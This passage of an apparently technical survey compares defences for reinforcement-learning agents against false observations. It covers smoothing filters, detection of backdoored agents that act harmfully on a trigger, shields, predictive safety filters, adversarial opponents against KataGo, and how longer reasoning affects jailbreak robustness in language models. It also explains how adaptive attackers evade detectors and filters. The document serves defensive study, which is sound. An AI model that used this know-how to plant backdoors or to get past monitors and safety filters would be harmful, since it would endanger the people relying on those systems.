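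Predicting the next frame does not fully solve this problem, although it could expose a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes. DMBP already uses the previous four frames to restore the current one, but those frames may also be false, as they are under SHIFT-I. If a pedestrian might step left or right, a model that predicts a single position will be wrong in one of the two cases and may give no indication of uncertainty, whereas a belief set contains both positions.

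### Averages, clipping and detectors

Many simpler filters need no trained model. Mohan and colleagues compared several in their June 2026 benchmark, RoAd-RL, which covers 192 combinations of six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence). They ran 600 episodes for each combination. Six of the defences appear in their main results:

- *Temporal smoothing* gives the agent the average of the last three observations.
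- *Median smoothing* takes the middle value of each input over the last five.
- *Gaussian noise* adds a small random error to each input.
- *Feature squeezing* rounds each input to one of 16 levels.
- *Outlier clipping* limits values that lie unusually far from recent ones.
- The *adversarial detector* flags suspicious observations and replaces each with the last one that looked clean.

The table shows the share of normal return that four of the agents kept, averaged over the budgets. A negative number means the average return was below zero. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is a training algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust.

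| Defence | Lander, SAC, PGD | Lander, DQN, one-step attack | Highway, DQN, one-step attack | Highway, SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0.793 | 0.969 | 1.004 |
| Temporal smoothing | 0.752 | 0.805 | 0.964 | 0.530 |
| Median smoothing | 0.656 | 0.794 | 0.953 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.556 | 0.728 | 0.965 | 1.003 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.846 | −0.453 | 0.983 | 0.302 |
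| Adversarial detector | −0.634 | −2.018 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

Temporal smoothing produced the best result of the benchmark, raising the SAC lander's score from 0.590 to 0.752. Mohan and colleagues call its performance consistently strong, but in their results it roughly halved the score of the SAC highway agent, which the attacks had hardly affected. An average of three readings effectively lags the current state by one step. This delay may matter more to an agent that makes continuous adjustments than to one that picks from a short list of actions, though the benchmark didn't test this explanation.

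On the lunar-landing task, outlier clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. With the detector, the DQN lander scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under three different attacks. Scores this similar suggest that the detector caused nearly all the damage. A lander's speed and angle change throughout its descent, so a filter that compares each reading with recent ones can mistake a real change for an attack. If the filter then gives the agent an old reading, the agent responds to a state that has passed, and the next true reading looks even more unusual.

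Rounding also did badly. Mohan and colleagues suggest that it suits images better than short lists of numbers, where the rounding error can exceed the attack. Many pixels in an image show the same object, so losing some precision in each may not matter much, whereas a lander has only one reading of its height.

### Detecting backdoored behaviour

A detector can also monitor the agent's actions. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for *backdoors*, which someone with access to training can plant in an agent. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in the corner of the screen or an odd movement by an opponent, and then takes actions that make it lose. Worst-case reasoning over small errors offers little protection against backdoors, as with other kinds of poisoning.

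PolicyGuard needs no access to the network's weights. Guo and Huang record 20,000 episodes without triggers and fit a Gaussian process to them. This statistical model gives each prediction a variance, which is high for inputs unlike those used to fit the model. At each step of a new episode, PolicyGuard computes the variance for the current observation and action. A high variance means the agent is doing something it rarely or never did in the recorded episodes.

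The model was built to score complete episodes, but a running agent hasn't finished its episode. Guo and Huang therefore join the history so far to the later parts of recorded episodes. They compute the variance at the current step for each combination and average the middle half of the results. Accuracy was best with at least 64 combinations.

Guo and Huang measure accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for pixel triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers based on an opponent's movements in four two-player games. One older detector scored higher on pixel triggers, at 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. When Guo and Huang wrote the backdoor into the agent's program as an explicit if-statement instead of training it into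 the network, that detector fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

These scores are too low for PolicyGuard to control a robot alone. In tests against a recent backdoor attack on Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and raised a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. A robot that braked at every alarm would keep stopping needlessly, while one that waited for several alarms would react late. Like a verifier, PolicyGuard also needs a separate rule for what to do after an alarm.

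Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the variance low, then tried to train an agent to take them when the trigger appeared. In both games, the training failed unless triggers appeared in more than 40% of the data. Above that level the backdoor worked, but the agent played worse without the trigger and the variance rose.

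This is good evidence against backdoors that an attacker has to train into the network, but weaker evidence against the if-statement version, which Guo and Huang consider practical, because that version needs no training that could fail. An attacker could program such an agent to take only low-variance actions after the trigger. How much harm such near-normal actions could do remains to be tested.

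### Attackers who know about the filter

If D is the filter and π the policy, the agent's action on observation o is π(D(o)), and a reading designed to fool π alone may not be the worst reading for the two together. Testing a filter against an attacker who ignores it can therefore make the filter look more protective than it is. With temporal smoothing, for example, suppose the attacker shifts every reading of the pedestrian's position 20 centimetres to the right. The average of three such readings is also 20 centimetres too far right, so smoothing hasn't reduced the error. It only slows the attacker down when he wants to change the direction of the shift. The attacks in RoAd-RL used the policy network and the current observation, and the filter processed the result afterwards, so the benchmark didn't include an attacker who plans around the average.

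Attacks coordinated over several steps have lowered the scores of agents defended by filters. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose each perturbation based on the earlier ones. In Pong, their attack cut the score of a DQN with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, from 18.2 to 3.0. It cut an adversarially trained DQN's score from 17.9 to −10.2, while the one-step fast gradient sign method cut it only to 16.1.

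He and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, which rebuilds each frame with a diffusion model. Against two older attacks, agents using it scored 13 to 14, while those using the median filter scored about 11 or lower. They report that both filters protected agents better than adversarial training did, but that the new attack still greatly reduced the reward with either one.

Research on image classifiers shows how much a defence's measured robustness can depend on the tester's effort. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion-based filter by training a simpler network to imitate it and computing attacks from the imitation. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the defended classifier still labelled about 68% of images correctly, probably because the filter's output varied too much from run to run for the imitation to capture it. A second attempt ran PGD for 100 iterations, and the estimated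 worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have thought the filter fairly safe. The filter used only nine denoising steps, so a stronger one might have held up better.

According to *TARO* (2026), a filter that adds little noise before denoising may leave the attack in place, while one that adds a lot may erase the details that identify the object. For a robot, this could mean that the filter removes a distant pedestrian from the image. *TARO* proposes a new filter for classifiers that combines several noise levels to avoid both problems. It also cites DiffBreak, a 2025 study in which smooth changes spread over large areas of the image made standard diffusion filters fail.

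Randomness and memory make an agent harder to attack and harder to test. Treating the attacker's problem as an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent has no memory. If the agent keeps a belief set, the attacker's best choice of reading may depend on that set as well as on the true state, so a proper test has to show the attacker both. In 2024, Sun and Zheng left open how to build an attacker that exploits the agent's belief.

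Venkatesh and colleagues built such attackers in 2026 for the 5-by-5 grid. The pessimistic agent's return averaged −159 against three attackers that saw only the true state, and −435 against three that also saw the belief set. None of them could make the agent discard the true state, but they could choose readings that kept dangerous cells in the set. These attackers were still far from the strongest possible. The same agent averaged −687 with accurate readings, because its caution kept it from reaching the goal, so an attacker could have done more damage by leaving every reading unchanged. All six attackers were able to do this, but they didn't learn to during training.

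## Planning several steps ahead: safety filters and search

CARRL, smoothing and belief sets can all improve the choice of the next action, but none of them predicts that action's consequences. They rely on the network's Q-values to account for those. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can check for danger several steps ahead, and can sometimes prove that it will still have a safe course of action after its next move.

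### What a model of the environment adds

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, define *decision-time planning* as a computation that starts each time the agent reaches a state and ends with the choice of one action. *Background planning* improves a policy or value function for many states before the agent reaches them. Both need a *model*, which Sutton and Barto define as anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action.

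CARRL also starts afresh from each observation, but it simulates no future steps and depends entirely on its Q-values to look ahead. Searching with a model reduces this dependence. A program that looks k steps ahead adds up the predicted rewards and uses the value function only for the states at the end. If the model is perfect and no value at the end is wrong by more than α, an exhaustive search gives action values that are wrong by at most

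γᵏ · α

With γ = 0.97 and α = 0.33, searching 50 steps ahead reduces the largest error to about 0.07. But a robot with 11 headings can choose among more than 10⁵² sequences of 50 moves, so real programs follow only the most promising ones. Sutton and Barto cite a backgammon program that chose better moves when it searched deeper, but took longer to choose them. They recommend decision-time planning mainly when the agent doesn't have to respond quickly.

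Deeper search does not correct a false starting point. If an attacker shifts the pedestrian's reported position, a robot that plans 50 steps ahead will still plan its route around the wrong position.

A wrong model also leads to bad plans. Sutton and Barto explain that optimistic errors often correct themselves, because the agent tries to exploit an opportunity and discovers that it doesn't exist. Pessimistic errors can last much longer. In one of their maze experiments, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps and the planning agent never found it, because its model contained no such path. Similarly, a robot whose model exaggerates how suddenly pedestrians turn may keep so far away from them that it never collects the evidence to correct the model.

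### Shields

A *shield* is a program that stops an agent from taking actions that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must stay as it is for at least three seconds after every switch.

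Building the shield takes four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. A program turns them into a state machine that enters an error state whenever the agent breaks a rule.
2. The designer describes the environment in a second, coarser state machine called the *abstraction*. It must allow everything the real environment can do, but it can omit whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use.
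3. The program combines the two machines into a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent loses if it reaches an error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid errors forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the error-free states and keeps removing any from which the environment could force the game out of the set.

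During operation, the shield blocks every action that could take the game out of the winning region. It doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could overflow before the agent can close it again.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states against every strategy of the environment. A shield takes the worst case over everything that might happen later, rather than over the states the agent might be in now, as CARRL does.

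A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces an action only if that action is unsafe. The second arrangement works with a trained policy whose weights are fixed. The agent can also submit a ranking of its actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. A DQN's Q-values provide such a ranking, and so would CARRL's lower bounds. In Sutton and Barto's terms, solving the game is background planning because it happens before the agent starts acting, but the shield is a decision-time defence because it checks each action.

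Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave a non-zero chance of a violation however well the agent behaved afterwards.

Shields were tested on several simulated tasks. In one, a DQN learned to drive a car round a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. That shield took 2 seconds to compute. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score.

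These tests provide little evidence of how well shields handle false observations, because the shields received accurate information. The Seaquest agent saw the screen, but its shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. An attacker who altered the screen could have misled the agent without affecting the shield. A real submarine's shield would have to rely on sensors, and a false oxygen reading could make it allow a fatal action.

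Recent work has made shields easier to build. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of a grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. In one test environment an opponent hunts the agent, and the tool computes a shield against the opponent's worst possible behaviour before training begins. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites shields for agents that observe only part of the state and for systems with unknown dynamics.

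### A backup plan for every action

Listing every possible state can work for a game, but it is impractical for a robot arm with several continuous joint angles and speeds. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) avoids the need for such a list by planning while the system runs. Its *predictive safety filter* lets an action through only if it can find a plan that would keep the system safe afterwards.

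The plan has to end in a *safe set*, a group of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For a wheeled robot in an empty room, this could be every state in which it is standing still. If u is the action that the agent proposes, the filter looks for N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

minimise ‖u − u₀‖

subject to three conditions:

- Each predicted state follows from the one before, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), and x₀ is the current state.
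- Every predicted state and action stays within its limits.
- The last state, x_N, is in the safe set.

If a safe plan can begin with the agent's own action u, the filter leaves that action unchanged (u₀ = u). Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that can begin a safe plan. In both cases, the filter carries out only the first action of the plan, then solves the problem again from the next state.

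If the filter finds no plan of length N at some step, it looks for one of length N − 1. Such a plan must exist, because the remaining steps of the previous plan form one. If the filter fails again at the next step, it shortens the plan once more. In the worst case, the system follows its old plan into the safe set, where the known controller takes over. So if the model is exact and the filter finds a plan at the start, the system never leaves its limits.

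For a model with errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger leave a margin that grows with each step of the plan. They scale the limits so that each equals 1, then reduce the limit at step i to 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε · (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

The designer chooses ε, and ρ describes how quickly a controller can bring the system back to its planned path. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by about 38% over a 20-step plan.

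They prove that for any such margin, there is some level of model error below which the system stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't specify that level, so they suggest finding it by running many simulations and lowering the permitted error until no run breaks a limit. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends partly on how well those simulations cover what can happen.

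The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. With the filter, a simple learning algorithm managed this after 8 attempts and never broke a limit, though it did break the limits when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate.

### Braking with an uncertain position

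This filter plans from the exact current state, so its proof doesn't cover a false reading. An invented braking problem shows how to add that protection. A robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and picks an action every half-second. If it brakes at rate a for the next half-second and then brakes fully, the distance it needs to stop is

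2 × 0.5 − a × 0.5²/2 + (2 − 0.5a)² / (2 × 2)

The sensor reports the wall 2.3 metres away, and the agent proposes to keep driving at full speed.

| Action for the next half-second | Distance needed to stop | Safe if the wall is 2.3 m away | Safe if the wall is 1.9 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 2.00 m | Yes | No |
| Brake at 0.17 m/s² | 1.90 m | Yes | Yes |
| Brake fully | 1.00 m | Yes | Yes |

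A filter that treats the distance reading as exact lets the robot drive on, because it could still stop 30 centimetres short of the wall. But if the perturbation budget is 40 centimetres, the wall may be only 1.9 metres away. The robot would cover a metre in the first half-second and then need another metre to stop, but only 90 centimetres would be left. It would hit the wall at about 0.6 metres per second. A filter that requires a plan to work for every distance in the ε-ball makes the robot brake at 0.17 metres per second squared, the smallest change to the agent's action that leaves a safe way to stop.

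The guarantee then holds even if the attacker keeps altering the readings. The robot can carry out the rest of its plan without another reading, provided it knows its own speed. If it makes a new plan, it checks that plan against every distance allowed by the new reading, including the true one. CARRL's certificate doesn't cover continued attacks, because its Q-values assume accurate readings from the next step on.

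The wall example is easy because the shortest distance is the worst case for every action. A pedestrian who might be on the left or the right has no single worst position, and the robot needs one plan that is safe for both. Such a plan may be hard to find, and a larger ε-ball makes it harder. It would be better to start planning from a belief set, which earlier readings have narrowed, than from the whole ball.

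### What the proof needs, and what it leaves out

The safety of the robot's plan depends on the accuracy of its model. If the floor is wet and the brakes can slow the robot at only 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot that is actually 1.9 metres from the wall will follow a plan it has judged safe and hit the wall at almost 1 metre per second. To prevent this, the designer has to know how weak the brakes could become and allow for it in advance.

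Shields have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the game so that any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its description. If the tank's inlet delivers 3 litres per second, the shield will still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow. They call the need for an approximate model the method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable because unsafe actions can't be identified without a model.

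Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that small deviations from the model can make their earlier filter fail. They add a second planning problem that penalizes violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works, but it doesn't prevent violations.

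The safe set can also be wrong. A robot stopped in front of a wall is safe as long as it stays there, but a pedestrian can walk into a stationary robot. For a robot in a crowd, the designer has to assume something about how people behave, for example that they will walk round a stationary obstacle.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only safety, not reward. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that their filter doesn't necessarily control a system well by any other standard, and a robot that waits forever passes every check. With a position budget of 40 centimetres, the robot in the braking example would never reach a charging point 30 centimetres from the wall, even with a perfectly accurate sensor. Policy Smoothing, by contrast, guarantees reward. It can guarantee that the robot will reach its goal in 74% of attempts, but the robot could collide in all the rest.

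### More search without a proof: Go

Many programs search ahead only to find better actions, without a list of forbidden states or a proof. Examining more possible futures might make a program harder to fool. Go is a favourable test of this idea because the rules are an exact model of the game and both players can see the whole board, so the main source of error is the network's estimates.

The main experiments use KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

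Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent makes only legal moves and loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a weakness rather than by playing well. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

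Search failed because it relied on the same faulty evaluations. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the opponent captured a large group of its stones. If the network evaluates every position wrongly until the capture, a search that stops short of the capture cannot detect the danger. Discounting does not reduce the effect of these errors at greater depth, because a win in Go counts the same however late it comes.

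Search can look like a better defence than it is if the attacker doesn't account for it. An earlier opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. When Wang and colleagues let that opponent simulate KataGo's search as well as its network, it won 88%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on versions of KataGo trained with defences against it. They trained a new opponent for each version. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' result for the original network.

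| KataGo network | Opponent's win rate with less search | Opponent's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no adversarial training | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, a year of adversarial training | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, 1.4 years of adversarial training | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
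| The same network, against a separately trained opponent | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

More search reduced the opponent's win rate in every row, but by very different amounts. The opponent in the second-to-last row still won 42% of games when the same network used 16 times as much search as it did in the last row. A defender who had tested only the weaker opponent in the last row would have thought 4,096 visits were enough.

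Tseng and colleagues also propose a test of whether search helps a program as much as it should. They measure how quickly the program's win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more, and compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest attackers, which targeted the networks' weak spot, extra search helped all the defended networks much less than it did against the copy.

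Search did increase the computation needed for attacks. Training an opponent to beat the network with nine rounds of defence took slightly more than four times as much computation at 1,024 visits as at 256. Much of the increase came from playing training games against a slower program.

### Misleading positions

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the board instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones that made no real difference to the game and checked whether KataGo then played a losing move. This is closer to an observation perturbation, although the extra stones are really on the board. The table shows the share of 19 recorded games in which they found at least one position where the added stones led to a losing move. A *simulation* is a visit, and one simulation means no search.

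| Simulations per move | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A small search clearly didn't undo the network's mistakes, though the rise from 84% to 100% is only three games and may be chance. Lan and colleagues explain that KataGo's search concentrates on the moves its network suggests. If the network gives the right move a very low probability, the search may never try it. At 50 simulations the search had more chances to find that move, and the attack succeeded less often. The remaining mistakes were also subtler. Amateur players could recognise all of the losing moves that networks chose without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search.

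These results overstate the danger in an actual game. Wang and colleagues argue that the altered game record implies KataGo had just played a pointless move. They also argue that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

Another change helped more than running 25 simulations and took much less computation. Lan and colleagues noticed that the network relied too heavily on the most recent move, so they averaged its suggestions over two versions of the game's history that ended in different moves. The attack then succeeded in 58% of games with one added stone and 89% with two. Computation at decision time seems to help most when it addresses the particular error the network makes.

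### Reasoning time in language models

Some language models trained with reinforcement learning write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Letting such a model reason for longer is another way to use more computation at decision time. Attacks in this setting are texts designed to make the model break its instructions, and they are not restricted to an ε-ball.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning protected two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks. They didn't train the models against the attacks or adapt the reasoning to any particular attack. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as reasoning time grew, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In some important cases, however, more reasoning didn't make the models more reliable.

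Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, possibly because a longer chain gives an attacker more text to exploit. A company that shows users its model's reasoning might therefore lose protection by letting the model think for longer.

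The benefit also depends on the model's training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds much more robustness to models that are already robust than to models that start with too little, and that differences in model size don't explain this. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because the model can then apply its safety instructions to them. Even light additional training on attacked inputs increased the benefit of longer reasoning.

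## Does the robustness come from training or from the decision rule?

Extra reasoning at decision time helped language models more when their training had already made them robust. Training and the decision rule are also hard to separate in belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which uses worst-case assumptions both to learn Q-values and to pick actions. An agent trained this way could use the greedy rule and skip the extra computation at each step if the protection lies in the learned Q-values, but not if it lies in the decision rule. Venkatesh and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effects of training and the decision rule.

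### The same Q-values under two rules

The main test uses a 5-by-5 grid on which reaching gold earns 10 points, hitting a bomb loses 10 and every other step loses 1. An episode stops after 1,000 steps, so a score near −1,000 means the agent wandered until the limit. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it.

For each of 500 random seeds, Venkatesh and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learning agent for 2,000 episodes and made two copies of its Q-values. They trained each copy for another 500 episodes under attack, while the agent chose its actions with the worst-case rule over its belief set. The copies differed only in the target they learned from:

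- *Pessimistic Q-learning* uses the pessimistic target, which assumes the worst over the cells the agent might be in next.
- *PB-GT*, short for pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning, uses the ordinary target, which takes the highest Q-value at the true next cell.

Each set of Q-values was then tested with both the greedy rule and the worst-case rule. Any difference in results for the same Q-values must come from the rule.

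The attacks came from 21 networks trained to mislead the agents. The last column of the table shows each agent's lowest score, either against any of these networks or without an attack, averaged over the seeds.

| Q-values | Decision rule | No attack | Attackers trained for this combination | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
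| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

The worst-case rule had a higher minimum score than the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-values and on 76.4% with the PB-GT Q-values. Under the greedy rule, the pessimistic Q-values did no better than ordinary ones, so an agent trained this way still needs the worst-case rule. The pessimistic target changes the value of each true state but doesn't make neighbouring states share a best action, so the greedy rule remains vulnerable to attack.

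Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the decision rule. The averages support this less firmly than the shares of seeds do. If PB-GT starts with the greedy rule, changing the rule raises the lowest score by 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic Q-values raises it by another 104. In the opposite order, switching to the pessimistic Q-values lowers the score by 25 points, and changing the rule then raises it by 231. Pessimistic training therefore helps only an agent that also decides pessimistically. Averaged over the two orders, the rule accounts for about 80% of the total gain.

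Six of the 21 attackers could see the agent's belief set, and these did far more damage to the agents that used one. With PB-GT's Q-values and the worst-case rule, the average return was −352 against attackers that saw only the true cell and −611 against those that also saw the belief. The second figure is worse than the −564 that the same Q-values earned under the greedy rule, but the greedy agent faced only attackers without this information. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained their attackers against only three seeds and reused them on all 500, so an attacker trained for one specific agent might do more harm.

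All the scores under attack are poor, and the protection greatly reduced the return when there was no attacker, from about 7 for the ordinary agent to −687 for the fully pessimistic one. The greedy rule scored a median of 7 with the pessimistic Q-values, so those values were mostly sound and the loss came from the cautious actions chosen under the worst-case rule. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the fully pessimistic agent scored lower with accurate readings than under any attacker. On these averages, it would do better than the ordinary agent only if the strongest attacks occurred in more than three quarters of episodes.

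### Continuous states and untouched weights

The worst-case rule did much better on a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the reported position by half a move. With PB-GT's Q-values, it raised the average return from −17.0 to 1.9 under an attack that searched for harmful readings. Without an attack, it lowered the return only from 4.6 to 4.4. With the pessimistic Q-values, it raised the return under attack from −15.4 to 0.8. Pessimistic training therefore added no measurable protection.

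This comparison used only five seeds and a favourable budget. Venkatesh and colleagues chose that budget after shorter trials because it reduced performance least when the agent acted greedily on the pessimistic Q-values without an attacker. In one set of those trials, the fully pessimistic agent's return without an attacker was negative at every budget.

The clearest evidence for the decision rule came from CartPole, where one test used no robust training. Venkatesh and colleagues took five ordinary DQNs, left their weights unchanged and added the worst-case rule over a box that tracks the possible states. Episodes end at 500 points, and the budget was 0.05 on each input, or about 2.9 degrees for the pole's angle.

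| Decision rule on ordinary weights | No attack | Random noise | Random-search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Worst case over random samples | 500 | 287 | 345 |
| Worst case over the tracked box | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The random-search attack tries 32 readings at each step and sends the agent the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. Further training made the results worse. After pessimistic fine-tuning of the last layer, the agent scored 484 under noise and 459 under the attack. PB-GT with the greedy rule scored 131 under noise and 134 under the attack, and its score without an attack also fell to 418.

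Stronger attacks showed that the score of 500 was not guaranteed. When Venkatesh and colleagues applied the most harmful of nine constant errors to the pole's angle and speed of rotation, the worst-case rule scored 429 and the greedy rule 179. In a two-seed test with the budget doubled to 0.10, the worst-case rule scored 140, and at 0.15 it scored 9, slightly less than the greedy rule's 17. They also trained a network to attack the worst-case rule, but it never made the pole fall during training. It therefore had no successful attacks to learn from, and its failure is only weak evidence that the rule is robust.

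Decisions took 6.8 times as long as with the greedy rule on the small grid, 2.3 times on the continuous one and 34 times on CartPole. A decision on CartPole still took only 1.14 milliseconds, but these networks are tiny. The rule checked only sample points in the box, so these scores are not evidence about certified bounds. However, a CartPole variant that used interval arithmetic over the whole box also scored 500 under noise and the random-search attack.

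Venkatesh and colleagues' experiment shows that one kind of pessimistic training fails to protect a greedy agent. It doesn't show how the worst-case rule compares with the best training-time defences, because they didn't test SA-DQN, WocaR-RL or CAR-DQN, which train a network specifically to act well under the greedy rule.

### Results side by side

Few experiments compare the two kinds of defence directly. Wu and colleagues tested CARRL alongside SA-DQN, RADIAL and adversarial training, and added random smoothing to every agent. On CartPole, they could not tell the methods apart when the noise was small. In the highway simulator, an agent trained with the PGD version of SA-DQN kept its actions stable over a wide range of noise. CARRL had some advantage because Wu and colleagues set its budget to the value that worked best under noise and attacks. All the agents used smoothing, so the results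 don't rank the methods as people would normally use them.

Sun and Zheng compared several training-time defences, including SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, with DP-DQN, which cleans each frame with a diffusion model before applying a worst-case rule. The training-time defences were trained to resist attacks with a budget of 1/255. In Pong, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN kept a perfect score of 21 under PGD attacks of 1/255 and 3/255, while DP-DQN scored just under 20. At 15/255, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost almost every point, while DP-DQN's score barely changed. In Freeway, DP-DQN was already ahead at 3/255, where a learned attacker cut SA-DQN's score to 9.5 and WocaR-DQN's to 12.3, while DP-DQN scored 28.3.

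Robust training did slightly better against small, familiar attacks and much worse against large ones. But nearly all of DP-DQN's protection in Pong came from its denoiser, so this result is weak evidence for the worst-case rule. The comparison also predates SHIFT, the attack that defeated DP-DQN with realistic false images.

### The case for a decision-time defence

The most practical argument for decision-time robustness is that it requires no retraining. A robot's owner can add CARRL to a DQN that someone else trained, and on CartPole its worst-case rule protected a network trained without attacks. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to changes in the environment. Its agent simulates a few steps ahead with an imagined adversary, which substantially improved performance when the physics of two simulated robots changed.

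But an agent that keeps its old weights also keeps the assumptions they were trained under. CARRL's Q-values assume accurate readings from the next step on, and nobody has checked them in the unfamiliar states a cautious robot may reach. The adversary in *Post-Hoc Robustness* similarly looks for states with a low ordinary value, which ignores any later interference. The paper offers no formal guarantee, but argues that this shortcut makes sense in many control problems. For example, a robot that is about to fall over is in trouble whether or not the adversary acts again.

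Another argument is that the owner can change the budget while the robot is in use. Everett and colleagues suggest adjusting it as a sensor's noise changes, but a network trained for one budget can't be adjusted this way. However, someone still has to know how large the error is. A budget that is too small voids the certificate, and one that is too large can stop the robot from reaching its goal. On CartPole the budget was easy to change, but the rule still failed at budgets only two or three times larger than the one at which it kept a score of 500.

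The formula CARRL uses to certify its decisions works for any action, so the owner of a robustly trained agent could also compute a certificate for every decision, with about the same amount of computation per step. The certificates, which supporters also cite in CARRL's favour, are therefore a weaker reason to prefer it than they seem.

A small certificate does not always mean that the robot is safe either. If a network outputs 0.5 for passing on the left and 0.4 for passing on the right, whatever it observes, every decision to pass on the left has a certificate of zero, even when a pedestrian is standing there. Training that flattens the Q-values can shrink the certificates in the same way without making the robot safer.

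### The case for a training-time defence

A robustly trained network needs only one forward pass per decision. The time saved matters for large networks and fast machines, and matters much less for a small robot that can spare a millisecond. But robust training on an Atari game takes many hours, and if the owner wants each decision certified, the agent still has to compute bounds at every step.

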